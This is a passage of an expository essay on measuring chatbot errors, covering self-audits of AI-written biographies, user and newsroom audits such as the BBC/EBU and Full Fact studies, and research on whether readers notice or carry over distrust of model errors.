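
### Replacing the second opinion

Relatives and colleagues are the nearest thing to a crowd with direct knowledge of the subject's life. A sister knows about the subject's childhood and a colleague about their work, so each should judge only what they know and mark the rest "don't know". They should also work separately from the subject. Suppose the subject marks 8 claims as false, and the sister, who knows enough to judge the same claims, marks 6, including 5 of the subject's 8. Her 6 are then probably about five eighths of all the false claims, which puts the estimated total at 9.6. Together they found 9, so they may have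 missed one.

This calculation assumes that neither judge rejected a true claim and that they miss false claims independently. If both believe the same false family legend, they will both accept it and the estimate will be too low. Community Notes suggests a partial remedy, choosing a second judge who does not share the subject's loyalties or interests. If Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger agreed on a claim about who founded Wikipedia, their agreement would be much better evidence than agreement between Wales and a friend. Adding a second judge also reduces the subject's privacy, so the subject should be able to remove claims before anyone else sees them.

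Documents can settle some claims without relying on another person's memory. Checking every claim would take too long, so the tester can draw a random sample that includes some claims the subject accepted and some they rejected. If subjects chose the claims, they would favour facts they are sure of. If documents contradict 2 of 50 verdicts, the best estimate is that 4 percent of the subject's verdicts are wrong, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. This estimate covers only documented claims, and people may be less reliable about private events, which leave fewer records.

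Asking the same questions again a few weeks later, in a different order, reveals carelessness and guessing. If a subject slips at random on 5 percent of the claims each time, the two sets of marks will differ on about 9.5 percent (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). But a student who wrongly remembers a D as a C will probably give the same wrong answer twice, so consistent marks do not prove that a memory is correct. Repetition may also make a false claim feel familiar, so the tester should treat the first set of marks as official.

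The tester can directly measure the subject's detection rate and false-alarm rate by adding claims to the biography that documents have already shown to be true or false. These planted claims don't count toward the model's score. The false ones should resemble the model's own errors, such as a job that starts two years too early, rather than something almost anyone would notice, such as an invented Nobel prize. Another model's biography of the same subject is a good source of planted claims, as long as documents can settle them.

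Subjects should know in advance that the text contains planted falsehoods and learn afterwards which claims they were, since a convincing falsehood could otherwise alter their memories. A single biography can hold only a few planted falsehoods. If a subject catches 9 of 10, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 55 percent and nearly 100 percent. Thirty subjects with 10 each would provide 300 planted falsehoods, enough to estimate the average detection rate fairly precisely, but not to judge any one person's reliability.

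## Audits by users, newsrooms and election officials

A self-audit involves one person and one chatbot. Researchers and institutions have run larger checks on the same principle, that the people a system affects may notice errors its developers miss. In a participatory audit, these people choose, run or judge the tests. Most early participatory audits looked for unfair treatment by programs that score, sort or crop things. Newsrooms, election officials and fact-checkers have since used similar methods to measure whether chatbots' answers are true.

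### Users who notice a problem

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping of tall photos often seemed to keep a white face and cut out a Black one. Many posted test pictures with one face at the top and another at the bottom to see which one the tool kept. Twitter said it had tested the tool for racial bias before release and found none. The company then ran a larger analysis and found a small preference for white faces, about 4 percentage points away from equal treatment. In 2021 it largely abandoned automatic cropping.

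In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen and colleagues analyse several cases in which users noticed a problem during ordinary use, told others and worked out together what might be causing it. They argue that users can find problems that organised audits miss, even without knowing anything about the algorithm. Users run into many situations that developers don't think to test.

The writers who published ChatGPT's false biographies of them in 2023 did much the same thing. Both kinds of evidence are skewed because people share the most striking examples. Someone reading Twitter in 2020 might have concluded that the tool nearly always cut out Black faces, and it took an analysis of many photos to find the rate. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that some of these audits have led large technology companies to change or drop an algorithm.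 But such changes usually take publicity, which a private person with a false biography will struggle to get.

### From a few labels to a whole system

Auditing a whole system normally means labelling thousands of its outputs, which is more than one volunteer will do. In *End-User Audits*, Lam and colleagues (2022) had a program do most of the labelling. They used their tool, IndieLabel, to examine a popular model that scores online comments for toxicity.

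1. The participant rates a small sample of comments.
2. The program compares these ratings with those of many earlier raters and predicts how the participant would rate all the other comments, much as a film website predicts which films somebody will like.
3. It shows the topics on which the predicted ratings differ most from the toxicity model's scores.
4. The participant reads comments on those topics, decides whether the model is wrong, and writes a report.

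Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that experts had already reported and others that had received little attention. For example, the model missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

The group of seventeen is small, and most of the labels behind each report are predictions. The predictions work because people's opinions about a rude comment overlap. The method would fail in a self-audit, because where a participant works can't be predicted from where other people work.

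*WeAudit* (2025) presents a tool for auditing image generators. Users compare the pictures from two prompts side by side, discuss what they notice with others, and report it to the developers. The tool's designers tested it with users and interviewed people who build AI products. The designers learned mainly how to help users notice possible harms and describe them in enough detail for a company to act. The study is weaker evidence that users find what experts have missed.

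*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that collects real chatbot conversations from members of a community, along with what each person wanted and whether they think they got it. This avoids artificial test questions, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject may be satisfied with a false answer.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) adds AI agents that suggest prompts, point out possible failures, draft the report and combine findings from many sessions for developers. The agents save work, but they may steer users towards problems that a model can already recognise. For instance, an agent would have had little reason to flag the titles that models invented for Adam Kalai's dissertation, because they all looked plausible.

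### How a model treats the person asking

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) propose testing how a model treats the person it is talking to, whereas most research on bias tests what it writes about other people. An auditor sends the same request many times and changes only a clue to who is asking, such as a name, a style of writing or a remark about going to church. In a case study, they varied Chilean first names and surnames across nine kinds of task. The vocabulary, tone and content of three models' answers changed with the name, most consistently for requests about employment.

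Researchers write all the prompts in such an audit, so users take no part in it. A change of tone doesn't make an answer false, either. Abeliuk and colleagues list a measure of whether the stated facts change with the user, but did not apply it in the case study.

That measure would be useful for self-audits, because other people may also ask about the subject. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may get a different biography from the one the applicant checked. A subject can test for this by having a friend send exactly the same question from another account.

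### Journalists who check answers about the news

News organisations have run the large-scale audits most similar to the self-audit, judging answers that drew on their own reporting. In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use BBC sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website but lifted the block for the test. BBC journalists who were experts on the topics rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and several other qualities. They found significant issues in 51 percent of the answers, as Tobitt (2025) reports in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*.

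Factual errors were less common. According to Advanced Television's *Issues with over half the answers from AI assistants* (2025), 19 percent of the answers that cited the BBC introduced a wrong statement, number or date. One error, from Gemini, was the claim that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) advises smokers to quit by methods other than vaping, although the NHS recommends vaping as a way to quit. The BBC also said that 13 percent of the quotations from its articles were altered or did not appear in the article. Tobitt reports eight faulty quotations and 62 answers that quoted the BBC, so the 13 percent seems to be a share of answers rather than quotations.

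OpenAI was the only company to respond immediately, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its statement was about its work on citations, not about factual errors.

The BBC then ran a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In it, 271 journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions and 353 answers to questions that individual broadcasters had added. The same four assistants generated the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, in their free versions and with web search. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

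The organisers took the shared questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", without considering how hard they were. They preferred questions on topics that many of the broadcasters had covered. For each quality, a journalist chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

Overall, 45 percent of the answers to the shared questions had at least one significant issue. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

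### What the 45 percent combines

The EBU and BBC published the number of answers with each kind of problem. The table converts these numbers into shares of each assistant's answers. The row for quotations covers only answers that contained a quotation.

| Significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual inaccuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
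| Inaccurate quotation | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Poor or missing sources | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Missing context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Any significant problem | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |

Gemini was by far the worst assistant by the headline figure because of its sourcing, though it had the fewest serious factual inaccuracies. In 42 percent of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54 percent it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as crediting Radio France while linking to another source. The EBU and BBC suspect that the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources caused this. If so, people who ask without that instruction will see less of it. Leaving Gemini out would lower the overall figure from 45 to about 34 percent.

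A claim without a source is harder to check but may still be true. An answer can also mislead without stating anything false. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy, and left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes the same pattern in other tests, where chatbots got the facts right but failed on context and judgement.

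The 17 percent for factual inaccuracy is therefore the figure most like an error rate, but it counts answers, not claims. Like the share of Wikipedia articles that contain an error, it can be high even when few claims are false. If each answer made ten independent claims, an error rate of just under 2 percent per claim would produce the 17 percent figure. When minor inaccuracies are included, 48 percent of answers had at least one error, which corresponds to about 6 percent per claim under the same assumption.

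The rates also depend heavily on the question. The journalists found a significant issue other than sourcing in 48 percent of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and in 9 percent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Facts alone can't settle another of the 30 questions, whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator.

The journalists had first-hand knowledge of only part of what they judged. Broadcasters know what they have published, much as people know where they have worked. Portugal's RTP could tell at once that Perplexity was wrong to say RTP had no articles on why people hate Tesla, and Norway's NRK recognised that links to its site pointed to pages that had never existed. But journalists had to look up the death toll before they could judge an answer about how many people died in an earthquake in Myanmar.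 Some reported that a single answer could take several hours to check.

In 288 answers, or 11 percent of the total, the assistant cited the broadcaster's own work and significantly misreported it. Of the results, this one most resembles a self-audit.

BBC journalists took part in both studies, so their ratings allow a rough comparison over six months. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent. The share with serious accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance, given only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The second round also had fewer questions about breaking news, on which assistants do badly.

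Reuters asked the companies to comment on the larger study, but its article, *Top Chatbots Found to Misrepresent News*, gives only their earlier statements. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce hallucinations, and Google had said it welcomed feedback. Perplexity claimed 93.9 percent accuracy for its "Deep Research" mode, but the journalists had tested its default mode.

DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the broadcasters were looking for a way to continue the research on a rolling basis. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

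*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, is the closest thing to a newer version. The study tested six chatbots on 14 days in February 2026. A program wrote 2,100 factual questions from each day's BBC reports in six languages, and another program scored the answers. The best systems correctly answered more than 90 percent of multiple-choice questions about events reported only hours earlier, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percent when they had to answer in their own words. The test covers only short facts, so it does not replace the journalists' ratings of sources and context.

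### Election officials and voters' questions

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news site Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, invited about 40 people to test five models that have long since been replaced: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. The testers included journalists, AI researchers, and state and local election officials, who answer voters' questions as part of their job.

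The group asked each model 26 questions that a voter might ask, and small panels rated the answers. An answer counted as faulty only if a majority of its raters agreed. The panels judged about half of the answers inaccurate, 40 percent harmful, 38 percent incomplete and 13 percent biased. An answer could have more than one of these faults. Llama 2, for example, told voters in California that they could vote by text message. A California election official would know at once that this is false, but a new voter might not.

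Separate ratings for inaccurate and incomplete answers make these results easier to interpret than a single figure would. With only 130 answers, though, the share of inaccurate ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 60 percent. The organisers also queried the models through developer APIs rather than the companies' consumer apps. Meta objected that the public did not use Llama 2 in this form, and said its own chatbot mostly directed people who asked the same questions to official sources.

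### Claims that nobody had debunked yet

From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini just before publishing their own article, and again afterwards. The design resembles a self-audit in one respect, since the testers knew the answer before there was a published article for the models to copy it from.

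In August 2026 the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months. It gave no total number of questions, so nobody can work out an error rate. Its published list has 33 entries from before publication and six from afterwards, five of which repeat mistakes the model made the first time. An entry often covers several models, and counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication.

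| Model | Wrong answers before publication |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Of the 33 entries, 27 concern pictures or videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake photo of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real. Assessing images is a different skill from recalling facts in text, so the trial is weak evidence about errors in biographies.

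In the second round of questions, after Full Fact's article was online, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair photo corrected itself, and models often cited the charity's work when they changed an answer. But two versions of Gemini still described an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photo from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, then wrongly said that he was not the mayor of New York. Overall, assistants with web search improve a good deal when someone publishes the right answer, but nobody ever publishes one for most false claims about private people.

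X did not comment on Grok's errors. OpenAI replied that Full Fact had used the developer interface rather than ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Google also objected to the use of the developer interface, and said the models were out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest errors, which supports Google's second point. Google added that its public website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran the retest only after Full Fact had contacted it, when the charity's articles were presumably online, so the result is weak evidence of how the website would have answered before then.

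### Participants, questions, judges and models

These audits share four weaknesses, and no single design avoids them all.

People who join a user-driven audit have usually seen something go wrong, so they are not typical users. Paying strangers through crowdwork sites widens the group, as it did in the survey of 303 people who checked GPT-4o's guesses about them. But according to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), these sites may not be the most productive source of auditors, and less work has gone into tools for particular communities. The EBU study reduced selection bias by giving every broadcaster the same 30 questions, so that no journalist could report only the answers that had gone wrong. Statisticians can also partly correct for who takes part.

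Questions that testers choose to provoke failure produce much higher error rates than ordinary ones. NewsGuard tests chatbots every month on false claims that are already spreading. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports that chatbots repeated such claims twice as often as a year earlier, partly because they declined fewer questions. The results may have improved since then. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard and the broadcaster NPR that used false stories from China, Iran and Russia. In that test, chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

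Full Fact's work shows how much the choice of questions matters. Its trial on false claims produced a long list of errors, but for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* the charity asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, some simple and some politically contested. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims about the sensitive subjects. The chatbots mostly erred by giving out-of-date information or by presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as general. The two results are compatible, because questions about viral falsehoods show how chatbots cope when somebody is trying to deceive the public, while everyday questions come closer to what most users experience.

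The judges often have an interest in the result. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the EBU study, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Fact-checkers would lose part of their purpose if chatbots could do their work. As precautions, the EBU and BBC hid the assistant's name from the journalists, and project teams checked the evidence for every significant issue. Checking only the reported issues removes false alarms but cannot find errors that the first journalist missed. Hiding the name does not help if a journalist dislikes all chatbots. Suzgun and colleagues went further by publishing their data and the chatbots' answers, so sceptics can rescore the answers.

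None of the newsroom studies included human-written answers for comparison. If the organisers had mixed in short, unlabelled explanations by reporters, the ratings would have shown how often journalists find significant issues in one another's work. The EBU and BBC accept that all media organisations sometimes make the same kinds of errors. Without a human baseline, it is hard to say how much of the 14 percent for missing context is the assistants' fault and how much comes from answering a large question briefly.

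Models also change faster than institutions publish studies of them. By the time the EBU study came out in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, although Gemini still ran on the same model. Full Fact's daily questions and the automatic scoring that Suzgun and colleagues used both shorten the delay. Repeating an old set of news questions would not, because the questions get easier as reliable accounts appear online. An earthquake's death toll, for example, is much easier to state after a year than in the first week.

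Self-audits largely avoid this last difficulty. A person's birthday and first employer stay the same, so they can ask each new model the same questions on the day it is released. The exception is when the person has published the results. Gareth Saunders's list of what ChatGPT got wrong about him in 2023 is now on the web with his corrections, and an assistant that finds the list can answer correctly without knowing anything else about him.

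## Errors that readers miss in unfamiliar subjects

Somebody who finds a dozen errors in a chatbot's account of their life may still believe what it tells them an hour later about a rash or a tax rule. In a speech, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) named this habit in newspaper readers the "Gell-Mann amnesia effect". He argued that readers notice when a journalist confuses cause and effect in a story on a subject they know well, then turn the page and read the foreign news as if it were reliable. Crichton had discussed the idea with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and joked that he used the famous name to make himself and the effect sound more important.

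Crichton told an anecdote and offered no data. Many people recognise the experience, but that does not show how common it is, because readers who cancelled their subscription after one bad article about their own profession have no such experience to report.

### How often the source errs, how often readers notice, and how much they trust it

Crichton's claim combines three quantities that researchers can measure separately: how often the source is wrong, how much the reader trusts it, and the detection rate, which is the share of false claims that the reader marks as false. Researchers measure trust by asking people whether they believe a text or by watching whether they act on it.

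People who overestimate how many errors they would notice in an unfamiliar subject can seem to have forgotten the errors they noticed in a familiar one. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims about nursing and 100 about employment law, and 10 in each set are false. A nurse notices eight of the false claims about nursing and two of those about law, so the chatbot seems to her to make four times as many errors about nursing. She trusts it more on law because she assumes she would notice errors there just as easily, not because she has forgotten the errors about nursing.

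The same problem affects surveys that ask people where they have come across false answers. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), most of the subjects that computer engineering students mentioned were in or near their own field, such as programming, mathematics and electrical engineering. About a quarter of their comments were about general information or unfamiliar topics. These answers are consistent with the chatbots making more errors about engineering, the students asking about it more often, or the students being better at spotting errors there.

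Some people know that they can't tell whether a language model has given them false answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 percent of participants said they had received false answers from a language model, 18 percent said they had not, and 14 percent were unsure. One participant wrote that they hadn't noticed any but could not rule it out. The 18 percent may include people who had read false answers without noticing.

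### Experts and novices reading Wikipedia

The best-known evidence against Crichton's story comes from Chesney (2006), *An empirical examination of wikipedia's credibility*. Chesney asked university research staff to rate the credibility of a Wikipedia article, either one in their own field or a random one. Those who read in their own field rated their articles as more credible than the others rated theirs, although they reported mistakes in 13 percent of them.

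This contradicts the first half of the story, since the experts did not find the coverage of their own field especially bad. It leaves the second half untested, because each person read only one article. The difference may also be due more to the readers than to Wikipedia. The Institute for the Future of the Book's *getting beyond accuracy in the wikipedia debate* points out that academics are naturally more guarded about subjects outside their specialism. The study was also small. Chesney's abstract reports that 21 percent of 258 people responded, which is about 54 people, while the Institute mentions 69 participants. If about half of them were experts, the 13 percent represents around four articles.

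Lucassen (2013) describes a larger experiment in a doctoral thesis on trust in online information. The 657 participants, all Dutch or Belgian, came from car forums and general forums. Anyone who worked in the motor trade or had cars as a hobby counted as an expert. Each participant read one of three short Wikipedia articles about engines, either in its original form or with some facts changed to their opposite. One altered article claimed that V-shaped engines take up more space than other types, when they take up less. Participants did not know that the experiment was about credibility until they had finished reading. They then answered yes or no to whether they trusted the information.

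The table shows the share of readers who trusted the original articles and the share who trusted the most heavily altered ones, in which the opening definition and half of the concepts were wrong.

| Reader | True article | Falsified article |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar with cars | 82% (60 of 73) | 65% (53 of 82) |
| Unfamiliar with cars | 70% (60 of 86) | 73% (64 of 88) |

Falsifying the article reduced trust by about 18 percentage points among people who knew about cars and made no clear difference to the others. With groups of this size, the true drop among the experts could be from about 4 to 31 points. The experts also trusted the true article more than the novices did, which agrees with Chesney's result, though that gap could be due to chance. Knowing a subject seems to make people more willing to believe true statements about it and less willing to believe false ones.

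Even so, about two thirds of the experts trusted an article in which half of the concepts were wrong. The errors were not subtle, since two garage owners whom Lucassen showed the original and altered statements side by side identified the correct and incorrect ones with 92 percent accuracy. But many of the hobbyists probably knew less than a garage owner, and nobody had told them to look for errors. Some may also have noticed a false statement and still trusted the article as a whole, so the experiment, which measured trust, can't give a detection rate. *The Wikipedia paradox* (2013), a news summary of the thesis, reports that serious errors have little or no effect on trust even among experts. This understates the drop in the table.

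The reasons people gave for their verdicts help explain the novices' figures. Among the experts who gave a reason, 38 percent referred to the facts in the article, compared with 7 percent of the novices. The novices mostly mentioned how the article looked and read, or Wikipedia's reputation. Lucassen had changed only the facts, so the false version looked as good as the true one.

Both of these studies compared different people, whereas Lucassen, Muilwijk and colleagues (2013), in *Topic Familiarity and Information Skills in Online Credibility Evaluation*, had the same 40 school and university students judge articles on both familiar and unfamiliar topics. The researchers first interviewed each student by telephone about their interests, then had them read ten articles, half of them on familiar topics, and think aloud while judging how credible they were. The students paid more attention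 to whether the facts agreed with what they knew when the topic was familiar, and relied more on features such as length, pictures and references when it was not. Their average trust in the articles did not differ significantly between familiar and unfamiliar topics.

The experiment shows that the same person checks familiar and unfamiliar texts differently, but it does not support Crichton because it did not measure how many errors that person misses in each. Lucassen and colleagues planted no false statements, and their low-quality articles were mostly short or unfinished, so a knowledgeable reader may have had few errors to find.

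### What readers miss in chatbots' answers

Readers of chatbot answers lack some of the clues that the students used. A poor Wikipedia article is often short and badly written, but a chatbot's false answers are usually as fluent as its true ones.

Even people who know the subject miss many errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) found incorrect information in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. Participants in their user study overlooked the false information 39 percent of the time. They also preferred ChatGPT's answers in 35 percent of cases, because the answers were comprehensive and well written.

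The 52 percent figure is outdated, since current models program far better than the ChatGPT of 2023. The 39 percent figure may be less outdated because it depends on the reader as well as the model. But the remaining errors in newer models could be harder to spot, and readers who see fewer errors may check less carefully.

In an experiment by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations raised their confidence without making the answers more accurate. Padding therefore makes it harder for readers to tell whether an answer is right, and it also distorts automatic scores.

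*The Chat-Chamber Effect* (Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos, 2025) asked people in India and Ireland to find out which openly gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender politicians had won office in their country, a subject few of them knew well. Some participants could use only ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 without web search, and the others could use only Google. In India, 25 people used each tool.

| Elected body in India | Correct with ChatGPT | Correct with Google |
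|---|---|---|
| State legislatures | 3 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| National parliament | 12 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Village councils | 0 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

ChatGPT often replied that no such politician had ever won office. In other answers it invented names or described activists as legislators. It mentioned Leo Varadkar, Ireland's first openly gay prime minister, to only eight of the 34 Irish users.

The table shows how often the tools were wrong. To learn whether people believed the answers, Jacob and colleagues interviewed 23 participants within a week. Many who had used ChatGPT trusted its answers and had not checked them, although the researchers had invited them to do so at the end of the task. One accepted the name of an unknown politician partly because the supposed election date fell within the period covered by ChatGPT's training data. Another believed a false report of four openly LGBTQIA+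 members of parliament because it fitted the growing acceptance where the participant lived. A third told friends about the surprising number of such politicians.

Some participants also changed their minds about politicians they already knew of. One had thought that a certain politician was straight, but ChatGPT's false answer convinced them otherwise. Readers who recognise a name can still miss an error if they don't know the particular fact, whereas the politician would have spotted this one at once.

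The interviews can't show how often readers in general notice errors, because the 23 people had volunteered, nearly all were in their twenties, and some had used Google. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and an assistant that searches the web would probably answer most of these questions correctly today. The reasons people gave are still useful, because a newer model's errors can fit a reader's expectations just as well.

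*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) shows that readers can also overlook correct information. In its experiment, 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese read answers to a student whose request for study resources included a false statement. The answers came from seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some plainly said that the statement was false, others only hinted that it was, and some endorsed it. Participants were told that their task was to pick useful search terms, so they were not looking for a correction. They rated the accuracy of the false statement before and after reading.

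When an answer plainly called the statement false, only 47 percent of the English speakers' ratings and 44 percent of the German speakers' ratings described the statement as inaccurate. When the answer only hinted that it was false, both figures were about 29 percent. The Chinese speakers differed in that plain refutation did not reliably change their minds. The models' answers to such requests averaged 47 lines, two or three of which contained the correction.

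These participants were not looking for a model's errors, so the percentages don't measure how often people detect such errors. Being busy with another task made their situation harder, but it helped that the answer in front of them contained the truth. Someone who reads a false answer about an unfamiliar subject usually has no such help.

People seem to know that they judge answers better in familiar subjects. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT. Most said they could judge its accuracy when they knew the subject, and others relied on checking other sources. They may be overconfident, given how much the programmers overlooked. Experts also tend to miss errors in details they aren't thinking about. For example, most scientists overlooked invented citation details in answers about their own papers.

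### Does distrust spread to other subjects?

If Crichton is right, errors in one subject should leave trust in other subjects unchanged. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested something close to this. The researchers had 240 people use one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. They wrote the assistant's answers in advance, which let them set how often it was right in each task. Each participant decided 30 times whether to accept an answer or act without it, and estimated the assistant's accuracy along the way.

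Biswas and colleagues compared the estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. One version of the method treats a person's starting belief as a number of imagined earlier trials. Suppose someone expects 80 percent accuracy, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen 8 right answers out of 10. They then see 5 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The ideal estimate is

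(8 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 65 percent

Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the ideal reasoner. In this example they would end up at 72 or 73 percent.

Some of this belief carried over when they changed tasks. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher in the next. A person who lowered their estimate by 7.5 points after a run of errors would therefore start the next task only 2 or 3 points lower than otherwise. This rough calculation suggests that people carry over only part of what they learned from the errors, rather than forgetting them entirely as in Crichton's story.

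Part of the link between tasks may come from temperament. People inclined to trust automation started with higher estimates, and they might give high estimates for every task, whatever the assistant did. The participants also saw evidence of the assistant's accuracy as they worked, whereas a chatbot user who reads a bad biography and then asks about medicine gets no such feedback on the medical answer.

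*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) reports a similar result with robots. About 30 people in each of two settings, household tasks and driving, rated their trust in a machine before and after seeing it succeed or fail at a task. Their trust changed most for similar tasks and less for different kinds of task. A biography is rather unlike a medical question, so seeing a model succeed or fail at a biography would probably have only a weak effect on trust in its medical answers. Poor results from one algorithm can even make people less willing to use unrelated ones, according to work by Richardson and others that Biswas and colleagues cite.

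People can lose trust quickly when they learn immediately that an answer was wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game with 60 questions about invented situations, so nobody could know the answers. For each question, a simulated AI system gave an answer and a confidence level. The player judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then saw the result. After the first ten questions, one group received five wrong answers with high stated confidence, but everything else worked normally.

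Players who saw a run of confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw none, and their bets stayed low to the end. They were also worse at judging when the system was right, with 78 percent of their bets correct compared with 89 percent in the other group. After the run of errors they earned about 4.0 cents a question, while the other group earned 5.2. A single confident error had no clear effect on bets in a further test, and more than five errors did not reduce bets much more than five did.

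This looks like the opposite of amnesia, since the players kept distrusting a system that had become reliable again. They may have differed from Crichton's newspaper reader because Dhuliawala and colleagues showed them every error, whereas nobody marks the errors in the foreign news. In a self-audit, people have feedback like the players' while they read about their own lives, but when they ask about something else, they have no more feedback than the newspaper reader.

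General distrust doesn't help much. According to *The Wikipedia paradox*, people with a negative view of Wikipedia were worse at judging whether a particular article was trustworthy. Someone who rejects every claim will catch all the false ones, but with a false-alarm rate of 100 percent.

To test directly whether Crichton's claim holds for chatbots, researchers could give nurses and electricians the same model-written answers about both trades, some with known errors. Each person would mark each claim as true or false and say how far they trusted the model on each subject. Half of them would first check a biography of themselves written by the model. Comparing the two halves would show whether checking the biography changed people's trust in the model and whether it made them better at finding errors.

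### How much trust should change

A chatbot's errors about a person's career may not be a good reason for that person to lose much trust in its medical answers. Models make more errors about people who have had little written about them, and far more has been written about a common illness than about a typical nurse. A nurse who finds that 60 percent of the claims in a chatbot's biography of her are false has little reason to expect the same error rate in its article about asthma.

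In Crichton's newspaper example, different reporters cover physics and foreign affairs, so a bad article by one is weak evidence about the other's work, though both may share an editor with low standards. With a chatbot, the same model usually answers questions on both subjects, which strengthens the case for treating errors in one as a reason for some distrust in the other. But the training text about the two subjects can differ as much as two reporters do.

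What carries over best is probably the model's tendency to guess when it lacks the facts. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a chatbot is a frequent guesser, which invents an employer for an unknown person 80 percent of the time, or a cautious one, which does so 20 percent of the time. If it invents an employer for the user, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is a frequent guesser from 50 to 80 percent:

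(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

That should make the user more suspicious of the model's answers about rare diseases, minor court cases or the opening hours of a village museum, where it may again lack the facts. It should matter much less for answers to questions that thousands of published texts answer the same way.

Even this step assumes that a model behaves the same way in different subjects. A developer may have trained it to be careful about private people but not about case law, or the other way round. A medical question may also trigger a web search, while a question about a name may not.

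Users who find errors in their own biographies as plausible as the invented titles of Adam Kalai's dissertation learn that false claims can look exactly like true ones. On an unfamiliar subject, then, the fact that an answer "sounds right" is very weak evidence that it is true. This holds even if the model is much more accurate on that subject than on the user's life. It makes sense to check the claims that matter, without assuming that most of them are false.

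### When an accurate biography creates too much trust

A self-audit can also make a chatbot seem more reliable than it is. A senator who asks about herself may get a nearly perfect biography, because she is one of the easiest subjects, with thousands of pages about her in the training data or easy to find online. If she concludes that the chatbot is reliable about people in general, she may believe its answers about a job applicant with hardly any online presence, who is one of the hardest subjects.

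The findings of Biswas and colleagues suggest that this would happen to some extent, since high estimates carry over to the next task just as low ones do. They also found that people's belief in the assistant's accuracy was the main influence on whether they accepted its answers, so the senator's good impression is likely to affect what she does.

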